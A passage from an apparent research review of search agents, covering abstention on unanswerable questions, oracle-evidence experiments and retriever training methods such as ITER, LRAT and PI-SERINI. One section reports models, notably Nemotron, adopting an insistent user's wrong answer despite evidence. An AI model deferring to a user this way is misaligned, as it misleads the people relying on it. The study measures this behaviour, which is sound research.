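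False refusals can lower accuracy on answerable questions. With Haiku on HotpotQA, the language-model judge raised abstention on unanswerable questions from 40.7% to 57.3%. But it also refused at least one search on 51.7% of the answerable questions, and accuracy on those fell from 54.0% to 45.3%.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how many questions the corpus cannot answer. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 questions are unanswerable. The judge then produces about 17 more abstentions and costs about 78 correct answers. Even if every extra abstention replaces a wrong answer, preventing one wrong answer costs nearly five right ones. If q is the share of unanswerable questions, the gains and losses are equal in number when

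0.166 × q = 0.087 × (1 − q)

This gives q = 0.34, so about a third of the questions would have to be unanswerable.

The accuracy loss is much smaller than the share of questions with a false refusal because Haiku could search again. A more cautious detector can avoid the loss. With the looser reranker, Haiku's accuracy on answerable questions stayed at 54.3%, but its abstention rate on unanswerable ones rose only to 45.0%.

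The judge also removes irrelevant passages from searches it does not refuse. This may explain why Opus 5.5's accuracy on answerable Natural Questions rose from 54.1% to 58.4% with the judge, even though the refusals hardly changed how often Opus abstained.

### Papers withheld from a research assistant

*MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) tests Munin, an assistant that has to find a supporting quotation before it answers. Munin searches a research group's own collection of scientific papers and is more specialised than a plain ReAct agent. A separate component reads each paper and must either quote a sentence that supports the answer or report that it found none. The main model then decides whether to answer.

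The researchers chose 50 questions that each depended on a single paper. They turned off internet access and asked each question twice, once with the full collection and once without the 49 source papers. They repeated this with three language models.

| Model | Correct, papers present | Correct, papers absent | Abstained, papers present | Abstained, papers absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 64% | 4% | 30% | 86% |
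| Qwen3.8-27B | 54% | 4% | 42% | 92% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40% | 4% | 34% | 80% |

When the papers were removed, the system abstained on 80% to 89% of the questions it had answered correctly with them, and gave a wrong answer on at most 9%. These percentages are based on only 20 to 32 questions per model.

The result suggests that an agent can notice that a paper is missing when a component reports that it found no support. But Fischer and colleagues did not run the same questions on the reduced collection with an ordinary search tool, so they can't say how much the component's message helped. Their system was also cautious in general, since it abstained on 30% to 42% of the questions even when it had the right paper.

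### Questions that no document answers

Some questions would be unanswerable even with a complete corpus. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) collected 594 such questions and matched them with 594 answerable ones of similar topic and length. Some ask about the future or an unsolved problem. Others rest on a false premise, as in asking how many eggs tigers lay, or leave out a necessary detail, such as which Georgia is meant.

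Xie and colleagues tested nine models with and without a tool for searching Wikipedia. Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. But the models abstained less often on the unanswerable questions when they had search, with an average relative drop of 12.8%.

More than half of that drop comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. For the other eight models, the average fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%, and for Kimi-K2 it rose slightly. Search therefore did little to reduce abstention in most of these models, though they failed to abstain on about half of the unanswerable questions with or without it.

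Allowing more searches had a clearer effect on o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. As the limit rose from 0 to 19, its abstention rate fell from 52.3% to 46.3%. Its accuracy on answerable questions peaked at about seven searches.

A search can lead a model to a wrong answer. For example, when Kimi-K2 was asked for the latest coordinates of Atlantis without access to search, it replied that nobody had verified a location. After one search returned the Richat Structure, a rock formation in Mauritania that some people have linked to the legend, the model gave the formation's coordinates as the most promising location.

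Retrieved documents rarely indicate that a question has no answer. Xie and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini check the documents that five models retrieved for unanswerable questions. Depending on the model, only 13% to 22% of the documents contained any sign that the question was flawed or the answer unknown. People write mostly about what they know, so a search for something unknown tends to return documents about related topics.

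The models abstained on 89% to 99% of unanswerable questions when all the retrieved documents contained such a sign, and on only 16% to 20% when none did. Part of this difference may come from the questions, because a famous unsolved problem is more likely to have an article that calls it unsolved, and a model may already know that nobody has solved it.

To test the effect of the documents themselves, the researchers added ten artificial documents to the corpus for each question, explaining why the information was unavailable. This raised the average abstention rate across six models only from 50.2% to 53.8%. The researchers suggest that the new documents ranked too low or that other results outnumbered them. A refusing tool avoids both problems because its message replaces the search results.

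Adding examples of when to abstain to the prompt worked better. The average abstention rate rose to 63.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell from 71.4% to 69.6%. Examples of questions about the future or with false premises may help less when a passage is missing, because the wording of the question doesn't show that the corpus lacks the answer.

### Refusing partway through a chain

A multi-hop agent may also need to abstain after several successful steps. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Demystifying Deep Search* with WebDetective, a set of 200 questions that do not reveal the path to the answer. For one question, the agent is asked only to name Kane Cornes's father. It has to find Kane's brother Chad, then Chad's stepmother Nicole, and then Nicole's husband Graham.

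The researchers hid each intermediate name everywhere except on the page before it in the chain, so an agent could not skip a step by searching for a later name. This let them see exactly where the agent stopped. Every required page was still available, so missing evidence in this test means the agent did not follow the chain far enough. They counted an agent as lacking evidence only if it had not found a required fact and could not supply it from memory when asked directly.

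The refusal score is an F1 that combines recall, the share of runs without enough evidence that ended in a refusal, and precision, the share of refusals that came in such runs. The best of the 25 models, ByteDance's Doubao-1.6-Flash, scored 54.0%. GPT-5 scored 8.9% and o3-Pro 9.4%, although they were among the most accurate models, answering 50.5% and 56.0% of the questions correctly.

This score can mislead in a ranking, because it favours models that often lack evidence. Doubao-1.6-Flash lacked evidence on 45.5% of the questions, so it could have scored about 63% by refusing every one. GPT-5 lacked evidence on only 21% and would have scored about 35% the same way. Every model would have scored higher by always refusing. Doubao had the highest score but answered only 13.5% of the questions correctly.

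*HopRefusalBench* (2026) uses 889 multi-hop questions that have no answer. Each question follows a chain of linked entities, and an agent may retrieve and reason correctly for several steps before it reaches the point where it should stop. The benchmark distinguishes refusals that identify the right target from "pseudo-refusals", invented answers, and runs that use up their search budget. Of the ten models tested, the best refused correctly on only 42.9% of the questions.

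## Experiments that hand the agent the missing evidence

Deleting a document shows what an agent does when it can't find the evidence. Researchers have also done the reverse, giving the agent the evidence and counting how many of its wrong answers become right.

### All the labelled documents at once

Chen and colleagues ran the simplest of these experiments on BrowseComp-Plus. When they gave GPT-4.1 every document labelled as evidence for a question, it answered 93.49% of the questions correctly. This is an oracle condition, because no working search tool would have those labels. When GPT-4.1 had to search, it answered 35.42% correctly with a dense retriever and 14.58% with BM25. Without any documents, it answered 3.86% correctly.

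The result shows that for nearly every question, the documents contain the needed evidence and GPT-4.1 can work out the answer from it. Annotators judged the remaining 6.51% of questions answerable too, so Chen and colleagues attribute all of these errors to the model's reasoning. Some may instead come from faulty questions, since *FineVerify* found a few.

An oracle experiment doesn't measure how much a better retriever would help, because a retriever can only respond to the queries the agent sends. In an earlier version of the paper, Chen and colleagues also tested Qwen3-32B, which answered 83.25% of questions correctly when given the documents and 10.36% when it had to search. It averaged fewer than one search per question, so it never searched on some questions, and even a perfect retriever couldn't have helped with those. Chen and colleagues conclude that this model's main weakness is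 in combining reasoning with search, not in reading.

Like the similar test by Liu, Zhu and colleagues, the oracle changes more than retrieval. It gives the model whole documents instead of truncated ones. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 35.42% to 43.61% when it could open full documents during its search, so part of the gap came from text that the tool had cut off. The oracle also supplies more than an agent needs. On a subset of the benchmark, *CORE* reports accuracy well above the recall of labelled documents for every system tested.

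### An oracle inside the search loop

In *CoSearch*, Zeng, Collins and colleagues (2026) let the agent write its own queries. For each query, a dense retriever fetched a set of candidate documents, and the oracle moved any that contained the reference answer to the top. If none did, the order stayed the same. Average F1 across seven question sets rose from 0.546 to 0.626 for an agent with 7 billion parameters and from 0.440 to 0.558 for one with 3 billion.

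Zeng and colleagues argue that most errors start with the retrieval system, yet their oracle closed only 18% and 21% of the gap to a perfect score. This result doesn't disprove their claim, because the oracle helps only when the agent's query has already brought the right document into the candidate set. The oracle also doesn't promote bridge passages. In the North Star question, it would not move a passage that names Douglass as the publisher but doesn't mention his wife. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a ranker that Zeng and colleagues trained scored 0.587, slightly above the oracle's 0.584, so this oracle isn't an upper limit even for reordering.

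### A gold page at the top of the list

Pagadala and colleagues tested finding, opening and using a document separately. They ran two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Nemotron-3-Nano, as search agents on BrowseComp-Plus. Each agent searched under four conditions:

- In unaided search, the researchers changed nothing.
- In the placement condition, a gold page came first in the agent's first list of results, with its usual title and preview.
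- In the neutral condition, the agent received a passage without the answer before it started.
- In the decisive condition, it received passages that settle the question instead.

The agent could search freely in all four conditions. In each, it answered every question twice, once normally and once after a wrong hint. The hint was a wrong answer that the same model had given without evidence, presented to the agent as its own tentative guess. Each cell shows the percentage without the hint, then the percentage with it.

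| Agent | Gold page listed, unaided | Decisive source opened, unaided | Decisive source opened, gold page placed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 44 / 44 | 24 / 32 | 40 / 36 |
| Nemotron | 42 / 31 | 19 / 8 | 38 / 46 |

The agents failed to open a decisive source in more than half of the runs, even with a gold page at the top of the list. Placing the page there raised accuracy by 22.0 points for Qwen3.5 (95% interval 6.0 to 38.0) and by 10.0 points for Nemotron (−4.1 to 25.0). The page may have appeared too early. On a multi-hop question, a page that holds the final answer can look irrelevant at the first search, before the agent knows which person or place it is looking for.

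### The decisive passage in the context

Putting the decisive passages directly into the context worked much better. Compared with a neutral passage, they raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 (interval 35.4 to 66.0) and 22.4 points for Nemotron (interval 7.7 to 40.0). The gains over unaided search were only slightly larger, at 57.1 and 26.0 points, so the agents benefited from the passages' content and not just from extra text.

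Qwen3.5 searched about half as often once it had the decisive passages, and it answered correctly in 44 of 50 planned runs. Nemotron answered correctly in 21 of 52. In 19 of the 51 runs it completed, Nemotron kept searching until it reached its limit of 20 rounds, then returned no text, even when the researchers took the tools away and asked for a final answer. It gave a readable answer in 26 runs, and 21 of those answers were correct.

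Pagadala and colleagues also gave Nemotron the same passages and questions with no search tool, and it answered 93 of 104 correctly. As a search agent, Nemotron needed not only the evidence but also to stop searching once it had enough. A test without tools, like the oracle of Chen and colleagues, would not have revealed this second requirement.

These experiments are small, with 25 questions for Qwen3.5 and 26 for Nemotron, each run once per condition. The researchers chose questions that the model had previously answered wrongly and for which they had suitable passages. They also turned off the models' extended reasoning and limited the length of each response, which may have made it harder for Nemotron to finish. The scoring program rejected answers in bold type, and accepting them would raise Nemotron's correct answers from 21 to 25.

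### Twenty results instead of five

If agents miss evidence because it ranks too low, a longer list of results should help. Pagadala and colleagues tested this on 100 questions, with the wrong hint in place, by returning 20 results per search instead of five. Recall of gold documents rose by 8.6 points (3.4 to 14.0), but the share of runs in which the agent opened a gold page changed by −1.0 point (−7.0 to 5.0), and accuracy changed by 0.5 points (−5.0 to 6.0).

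The interval for accuracy is wide enough to include a useful gain. When the researchers repeated a set of Qwen3.5 runs with the same settings, accuracy went from 29% to 25%, so 100 questions are too few to detect an effect of a few points. Some of the extra gold documents may also have added nothing the agents needed.

### A wrong answer that survives the evidence

An agent that has already settled on an answer may keep it after reading the evidence against it. To measure this without the complications of search, Pagadala and colleagues gave four models passages from all the labelled documents for a question, including one with the answer. They used 709 questions but tested each model only on those it had answered wrongly from memory. The conversation contained either no earlier answer, the model's wrong answer stated confidently, or a message from a user who was certain of that wrong answer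 and asked the model to confirm it.

| Model | Correct, no earlier answer | Correct, confident wrong answer | Correct, insistent user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 93.7% | 93.7% | 90.2% |
| Nemotron | 73.2% | 57.2% | 40.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.5% | 95.4% | 94.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.9% | 92.9% | 82.4% |

Once three of the models had the evidence, their own wrong answers did little harm. Nemotron lost 102 correct answers and gained 18. When the user insisted, it gave the user's wrong answer 49.1% of the time. gpt-oss-120b lost 67 correct answers when the user insisted, but more of them became abstentions (34) than the user's answer (19).

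Evidence counts as "complete" here if the passages included the answer, even if they didn't prove every hop, so some of the remaining errors may still involve a missing link. In a smaller test with passages that the researchers had selected to settle nine questions, five models never repeated the wrong hint in 180 responses. The tentativeness of the hint and the clarity of the evidence probably both contributed to this result.

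When an agent has to search, a wrong answer can also persist because the agent never finds the evidence against it. In the 100-question search runs, the hint raised the share of answers that repeated it from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron. Eight of the ten Qwen3.5 runs that repeated the hint had retrieved the gold page, though only three opened it. None of the 21 Nemotron runs that repeated the hint had retrieved the gold page.

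A correct hint, which gave the agent the answer as a tentative guess, raised accuracy from 29% to 46% for Qwen3.5 and from 13% to 34% for Nemotron, so both agents still usually failed to give the right answer. The hint also raised recall of gold pages by 7.5 and 10.6 points, respectively. This supports the suspicion that in ordinary runs, agents find gold documents partly because they already have the answer in mind.

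### Text on the right topic without the answer

Pagadala and colleagues also gave the four models two kinds of text that lacked the answer. Neutral text came from unlabelled documents that BM25 ranked highly. Partial text came from labelled documents that support a clue but don't contain the answer, so this condition resembles an ordinary run in which the agent finds one required passage and misses another. The table shows how often each model abstained, averaged over the different kinds of hint.

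| Model | Neutral text | Partial evidence | Complete evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 41.8% | 27.9% | 1.3% |
| Nemotron | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57.8% | 42.6% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 31.9% | 21.2% | 2.4% |

Nemotron almost never abstained, whatever it received. The other three models abstained less often with partial evidence than with neutral text, although neither contained the answer. Some of the extra answers may be right, because a model can occasionally infer the answer from partial evidence. But the difference suggests that partial evidence makes a model more likely to guess.

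An earlier answer can also make a model less likely to abstain. With neutral text and no hint, Gemma abstained on 383 questions. When shown a confident wrong answer presented as its own, it abstained on 190 of these and repeated the wrong answer on 160. A ReAct agent's context similarly contains its own earlier conclusions, although the experiment replayed a finished answer rather than a thought from a search.

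### Rereading the evidence in a final call

*Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* proposes a way to keep early mistakes out of the final answer. The agent reads one paragraph at a time and keeps lists of what it still needs to know and what it has concluded. A program copies every sentence the agent reads into a store that the model can't edit. When the search ends, the program discards the lists and any answer the agent has proposed. It then makes a fresh call to the same model with only the question and the stored sentences.

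One question asks for the aunt of Humphrey, 2nd Earl of Buckingham. According to the paragraphs, Humphrey's mother was Eleanor de Bohun, and Eleanor's sister was Mary de Bohun. In an illustrative run, the agent read both facts but settled on a wrong candidate during its search. The final call, whose input did not include that candidate, answered Mary.

The paper compares the method with three others on 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 Mini. "Direct" is an ordinary ReAct agent. Agentic SSR uses extra model calls to check each action before carrying it out. Reflexion retries after a wrong answer, using written feedback from its earlier attempts, for up to five attempts in total.

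| Method | Average F1 | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence-Inference Reconstruction | 66.9 | 4.85 |
| Direct | 47.9 | 3.24 |
| Agentic SSR | 47.5 | 35.29 |
| Reflexion | 58.6 | 12.41 |

Reflexion had an unrealistic advantage, because a program with the reference answer told it when to stop. The new method still beat Reflexion in all six combinations of model and data set, by 1.1 to 15.9 points, although the smallest difference could be chance. Its lead over Direct ranged from 8.3 to 32.8 points. Formatting explains some of that lead. On MuSiQue with Haiku, the lead shrank from 11.2 to 3.8 points when the researchers counted only questions on which both methods gave a readable answer.

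A test on HotpotQA's full Wikipedia corpus isolates the effect of the final call more clearly. In runs where the agent had submitted its own answer, the final call raised F1 by 21.2 points with GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.9 with Haiku. The evidence was the same before and after the call, so the gain can't come from better retrieval. Some of it may come from shorter wording, since F1 penalises extra words.

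Of the 6,000 answers in the main test, 2,758 did not match the reference exactly, and in 1,248 of these cases the agent had missed at least one required paragraph. When the researchers added the missing paragraphs and repeated the final call, 335 of the 1,248 answers became exact matches, compared with only 17 when they repeated the call without adding the paragraphs.

The agent recovered some of these paragraphs itself. When it could choose up to two more to read, 174 of the 1,248 answers became exact. But in a working system, the wrong answers aren't identified in advance. When the agent was offered extra reading on all 6,000 questions, 211 answers became exact, 83 stopped being exact, and the number of model calls rose by 37%.

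### How much of the error the evidence removes

The share of errors that disappears varies widely between these experiments. The table counts unfinished runs as wrong. The last row also counts correct answers as wrong if their wording differs from the reference answer.

| Study and system | Wrong before | Wrong after | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | 65% | 7% | 90% |
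| Chen and colleagues, Qwen3-32B | 90% | 17% | 81% |
| Pagadala and colleagues, Qwen3.5 | 67% | 10% | 85% |
| Pagadala and colleagues, Nemotron | 85% | 59% | 30% |
| *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction*, both models | 46% | 40% | 12% |

On BrowseComp-Plus, most models can answer once they have the right text, so most of the error comes from failing to get that text to them. The failure can be in writing the query, ranking the results, or opening the right page. The last row differs mainly because the agent chose from only 10 or 20 paragraphs per question and had already read all the required ones in 55% of its inexact answers. Even with every paragraph for a MuSiQue question in one prompt, F1 was only 53.5 for Haiku and 57.8 for GPT-4.1 Mini.

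The errors that remain also differ in kind. After Nemotron received the decisive passages, 30 of its 51 completed runs still counted as failures, but only five of those ended in a wrong answer, and the other 25 gave no answer that the scoring program could read. On the multi-hop sets, most remaining errors are wrong answers the model gave after reading everything it needed, so no change to retrieval would fix them.

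## Trials of better retrievers

A better retriever is the most direct way to get missing text to the model, because it returns different documents for the same query and requires no change to the agent.

### BM25 and a dense retriever with the same agents

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues ran a range of agents on BrowseComp-Plus with BM25 and again with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a dense retriever with 8 billion parameters. Each search returned five results with either retriever. Each cell gives the BM25 figure first, then the dense retriever's.

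| Agent | Accuracy | Recall of evidence documents | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% / 70.1% | 61.7% / 79.0% | 23.2 / 21.7 |
| o3 | 49.3% / 63.5% | 56.6% / 73.2% | 25.9 / 24.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 28.7% / 42.9% | 35.5% / 52.6% | 19.5 / 18.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% / 36.1% | 23.0% / 50.8% | 11.2 / 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% / 35.4% | 16.4% / 36.9% | 10.4 / 8.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% / 10.4% | 3.1% / 7.8% | 0.9 / 0.9 |

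Every agent tested became more accurate, and nearly all of them searched slightly less. Qwen3-32B, which seldom searched, gained the fewest points of the six agents in the table.

Newer models have since superseded these. *Rethinking Agentic Search with PI-SERINI* (Hsu, Yang and Lin, May 2026) reported 83.1% on the benchmark with an agent that used GPT-5.5 and BM25.

A capable agent can make up for much of a retriever's weakness by writing better queries. When Chen and colleagues submitted each question as a single query, BM25's top five results contained 1.2% of the evidence documents, and the dense retriever's contained 14.5%. GPT-5 retrieved 61.7% of the evidence documents with BM25 by writing about 23 queries of its own per question.

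### Training a retriever on an agent's searches

General-purpose retrievers learn mostly from standalone questions. An agent writes its query partway through a run and may be searching for a bridge entity instead of the answer.

Researchers worked on this problem before search agents became common. Some multi-hop retrievers added the first passage they found to the question and searched again, so that a name in that passage could guide the second search. Other systems changed the index. HippoRAG (2024) links the entities in a corpus into a graph and follows links from the entities in the question, while RAPTOR (2024) arranges passages under a tree of summaries. A ReAct agent makes such links itself by reading a passage and writing the next query, so researchers have recently kept the ordinary index and trained the retriever on agents' queries.

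This training usually takes a query, one positive document that the retriever should rank highly, and several negative ones that it should rank lower. It adjusts the retriever to reduce

loss = −log [exp(s(q, d⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(s(q, d)/τ)]

where s(q, d) is the similarity between the vectors of query q and document d, and d⁺ is the positive document. The sum covers the positive and all the negatives, and the constant τ controls how strongly the closest competitors count. The loss falls as the query's vector moves towards the positive and away from the negatives. The hard part is choosing the positives, since nobody has labelled the right document for each query an agent might write.

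Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-R*, chose positive training passages by testing how each passage affected the rest of the agent's run. For each query, they retrieved 20 candidate passages, gave the agent each one separately, and let it continue to a final answer. A larger model also scored how well each passage answered the query itself, from 0 to 100. A positive passage had to lead to the correct final answer and score at least 60. If no candidate met both conditions, they discarded the query.

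The answer test and the relevance score each cover a weakness in the other. An agent given a useless passage may still answer correctly from memory or find the evidence later, while a relevant passage can mislead it. Dropping the answer test lowered average exact match by 1.1 points, and dropping the relevance score lowered it by 1.7. Including the original question in the retriever's input added 0.7 points.

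With the researchers' own agent, Agentic-R averaged 45.0% exact match on seven question sets, compared with 41.8% for the next best retriever. That agent had trained with an earlier version of Agentic-R, which may have favoured it in this comparison. On two agents from other research groups, Agentic-R led by about two points. The researchers' agent also searched less with Agentic-R than with the next best retriever, by about 10% on HotpotQA and 15% on TriviaQA.

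This method is resource-intensive, because it needs the correct answer to each training question and up to 20 continuations of the run for each query. *Learning to Retrieve from Agent Trajectories* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2026) takes its labels from what agents do in ordinary runs. Its method, LRAT, treats a document as positive if the agent opened it and the agent's later reasoning shows that the document was useful. The longer the agent reasons after reading a document, the more weight the document gets. Results the agent passed over are negatives. Across six agents, LRAT raised evidence recall on BrowseComp-Plus by an average of 27.5% relative to the same retriever without this training.

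### Telling the retriever what the agent already knows

LRAT's retriever takes only the current query as input, so it can't account for documents the agent has already read. *ITER* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often results repeated in 26,482 runs with ten results per search. From the eighth search onward, an average of only 3.9 of the ten results were new. More than half of the documents that agents had opened appeared again in a later search, often as the top result. This repetition helps explain why Liu, Zhu and colleagues found so many searches with new wording but no new evidence.

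In an example from *ITER*, the question is which player from Kobe Bryant's 1996 draft class returned to the team that drafted him and then won consecutive Most Valuable Player awards. The answer is Steve Nash. The agent checks Bryant and then Allen Iverson, and finds that each won the award only once. Its third query still contains "1996 NBA draft" and "MVP", so a retriever given only those words returns Bryant and Iverson again.

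ITER's retriever encodes the original question, the agent's latest thought, the current query and all earlier queries together. In the example, the agent's thought is to rule out Bryant and Iverson and look for a point guard. The training also uses three kinds of negatives: useful documents the agent had already read (weight 3), documents it had opened and found useless (weight 1), and results it never opened (weight 0.3). A useful document can therefore be a positive for one query and a negative for a later one in the same run.

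Chen, Wang and colleagues trained this retriever on 20,893 runs that ended in a correct answer, then compared it with other retrievers, using Tongyi DeepResearch as the agent. InfoSeek-Eval is a set of 300 multi-hop questions about Wikipedia, similar to their training questions.

| Retriever | Size | InfoSeek-Eval accuracy | BrowseComp-Plus accuracy | BrowseComp-Plus evidence recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
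| BM25 | – | 77.3% | 31.1% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3-Embedding, no further training | 0.6B | 58.0% | 32.4% | 47.9% |
| LRAT | 0.6B | 72.0% | 43.7% | 59.6% |
| ITER, current query only | 0.6B | 72.0% | 45.3% | 62.4% |
| ITER, adding the question and earlier queries | 0.6B | 79.3% | 45.7% | 64.1% |
| ITER, adding the latest thought as well | 0.6B | 78.7% | 49.2% | 66.1% |

When both retrievers receive only the current query, ITER's training beats LRAT's by 1.6 points on BrowseComp-Plus, or about 13 of 830 questions, and the two tie on InfoSeek-Eval. The 1.6-point lead is too small to show that ITER's training examples are better. The full version of ITER leads by 5.5 points, which is statistically significant.

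The extra input and the new negatives seem to depend on each other. Without the negatives for documents already read, the full version's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus fell from 49.2% to 43.5%, about the same as LRAT's. A retriever can learn to rank such documents lower only if its input contains some sign of what the agent has read.

More context did not always help. Adding the text of opened documents to the question and queries lowered recall from 64.1% to 55.0%. The older multi-hop retrievers relied on this kind of input, but they did not train with already-read documents as negatives. ITER does, so including a document's text pulls the query's vector towards that document while training pushes the two apart.

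Much of ITER's gain on BrowseComp-Plus comes from the agent's thoughts. With only the latest thought and the current query as input, accuracy was 48.1%. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) had already combined these two inputs in *AgentIR*, training their retriever on searches they generated from standard question-answering data sets. With Tongyi DeepResearch as the agent, they reported 68% accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus for their 4-billion-parameter retriever, compared with 52% for a conventional retriever twice its size and 37% for BM25.

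In the ITER experiments, the same agent with the same AgentIR retriever reached only 50.4%. The agent saw just 64 tokens of each result and could make only 50 tool calls, which may explain part of the difference. AgentIR's lead over BM25 was also smaller, at 19 points instead of 31. Scores from different papers are therefore a poor way to compare retrievers, even when the agent and the benchmark are the same.

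In the ITER experiments, a 4-billion-parameter ITER performed close to AgentIR. On BrowseComp-Plus, AgentIR retrieved more of the evidence with all six agents tested and was more accurate with four of them. On InfoSeek-Eval, ITER was more accurate with five of the six.

A retriever that encodes the agent's thoughts may also encode the mistakes in them. In the North Star run, a thought about finding Nell's wife would have skewed the results even further towards Nell. Neither study tests what happens when the thought names the wrong person.

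### BM25 with better settings and tools for reading

Hsu and colleagues argue that BM25 did badly on BrowseComp-Plus because earlier studies used it badly. They tuned its two constants, had each search fetch 1,000 documents instead of five, and gave the agent separate tools for searching, browsing the ranked list and reading documents. Each search still showed only five excerpts, but the agent could ask to see more of the list without sending a new query.

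Tuning raised k₁ from 0.9 to 25 and b from 0.4 to 1. In a document of average length, ten occurrences of a word now count 7.4 times as much as one, up from 1.74 times. This suits long web pages, since ten mentions of a subject in 5,000 words are much stronger evidence than one that the page is about it. Setting b to 1 applies the full correction for length, so that long pages don't rank higher just because they contain more words.

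The table compares their system, PI-SERINI, with the original BrowseComp-Plus agents, all using GPT-5. The accuracies differ slightly from those above because Hsu and colleagues regraded the original answers with their own judge.

| System with GPT-5 | Accuracy | Evidence documents shown to the agent | Searches per question | Cost of full benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent, BM25 | 58.3% | 61.7% | 23.2 | $400 |
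| Original agent, dense retriever | 73.0% | 79.0% | 21.7 | $361 |
| PI-SERINI, BM25 | 74.6% | 62.7% | 11.1 | $95 |

PI-SERINI's headline recall with GPT-5 is 90.5%, but that counts every document in the top 1,000, most of which the agent never saw. The agent saw at least an excerpt from 62.7% of the evidence documents, slightly more than the original BM25 agent did. It used half as many searches, and its accuracy was 16 percentage points higher. Being able to read past the first 512 tokens of a document probably explains some of the gain in accuracy.

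The researchers didn't run a dense retriever with the same browsing and reading tools, so the comparison can't show that BM25 is as good as a dense retriever for GPT-5. Those tools might have improved the dense retriever's results too.

In another experiment, they changed only the BM25 settings. With GPT-5.4 on 100 questions, tuning raised accuracy from 64.0% to 82.0% and the share of evidence documents shown to the agent from 50.7% to 70.4%. They tuned the settings on 100 of the benchmark's own questions, which may have inflated the gain, although tuning only two constants leaves little room to fit particular questions. This is strong evidence that ranking affects a capable agent's accuracy, even when the retriever only counts words.

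Retrieving more documents without showing them to the agent helped much less. As the retrieval depth grew from five to 1,000 documents, the share of evidence documents in the retrieved list rose from 70.5% to 95.8%, but the share the agent looked at never exceeded 74.7%.

Claude Opus 4.7 scored 69.8% with the same tools, and GPT-5.5 scored 83.1%. In the runs that Hsu and colleagues examined, Opus often kept searching for a weak candidate, while GPT-5.5 dropped candidates that failed and went back to the clues in the question. A better ranking would not have corrected what Opus chose to search for.

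### Searching the files directly

In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the retriever and gave their agents a command line, with the corpus stored as files. The agents can use *grep*, which finds every line containing a given string or pattern, and can chain commands, for instance to keep only the files that mention both a surname and a year. They can also read a few lines around a match without opening the whole document.

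With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the terminal agent answered 80.0% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly, compared with 69.0% for a retrieval agent using the same model and Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The terminal agent also cost less, at $1,016 compared with $1,440. It got 176 questions right that the retrieval agent got wrong, and missed 76 that the retrieval agent got right.

Of those 176 questions, the retrieval agent had found no gold documents for only 34, some for 83, and all for 59. Most of the terminal agent's advantage on these questions therefore came from something other than finding a first gold document.

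Li and colleagues examined this more closely on 100 questions with a small model, GPT-5.4 nano.

| Search tool | Accuracy | Share of gold documents that appeared | Tool calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 32% | 42.8% | 19 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 45% | 56.7% | 18 |
| *grep* and file reading only | 61% | not reported | 19 |
| Full terminal | 73% | 28.0% | 35 |

The full terminal found half as many gold documents as the dense retriever, but its accuracy was 28 points higher. The terminal found at least one gold document for 70% of questions and the dense retriever for 74%, and one is often enough. The terminal agent then used exact searches to find the relevant lines and check them against the other clues. It answered at least three questions correctly with no gold document in the record, so this measure of coverage may miss some of the evidence it used.

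The agent with the full terminal also made twice as many tool calls as the retrieval agents, but the version limited to *grep* and file reading made about the same number as they did and still beat the better of them by 16 points. However, the retrieval agents used the benchmark's official search pipeline, whose standard tool truncates documents, so some of the gain may come from access to the rest of the text.

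The results on other data sets are harder to interpret. The terminal agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 83.0% on six sets that include HotpotQA and MuSiQue, while the best retrieval agent in the comparison averaged 52.3%. The retrieval agent used a model with 14 billion parameters, so the difference reflects the model as well as the search tool.

### Filtering with Boolean queries

*Search, Inspect, Fetch* describes Sieve, a system that keeps the index but lets the agent set strict conditions. The agent does this with Boolean queries, which combine terms with AND, OR and NOT, and each condition can apply to one part of a page. For example, an agent could require "heatwave plan" in the title, "school closure" in a section and a date after 2020, and exclude pages with "workplace safety" in the title. BM25, a dense retriever or a combination of the two then ranks the pages that meet the conditions.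 The agent sees each page's section headings with a 25-token snippet and can fetch a single section.

*Search, Inspect, Fetch* uses Tongyi DeepResearch to compare Sieve with agents that open whole pages and with agents that fetch sections but have no Boolean filter. The table shows the versions that combine BM25 with a dense retriever, along with the best whole-page agent for each data set.

| Search method | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | BrowseComp-Plus |
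|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pages, best retriever | 43.7% | 26.1% | 36.5% |
| Sections, no Boolean filter | 40.5% | 24.6% | 34.9% |
| Sections with Boolean filter (Sieve) | 45.3% | 29.2% | 37.2% |

The filter raised accuracy by 2.3 to 5.1 points in all nine combinations of retriever and data set. The comparison is well controlled because the retriever, the number of results and the section tool stay the same. Much of the gain only makes up for the accuracy the agent loses by reading sections instead of whole pages. On BrowseComp-Plus, Sieve beats the best whole-page agent by only 0.7 points. The reduction in tokens is clearer, with Sieve using 21% to 51% fewer than the best whole-page agents.

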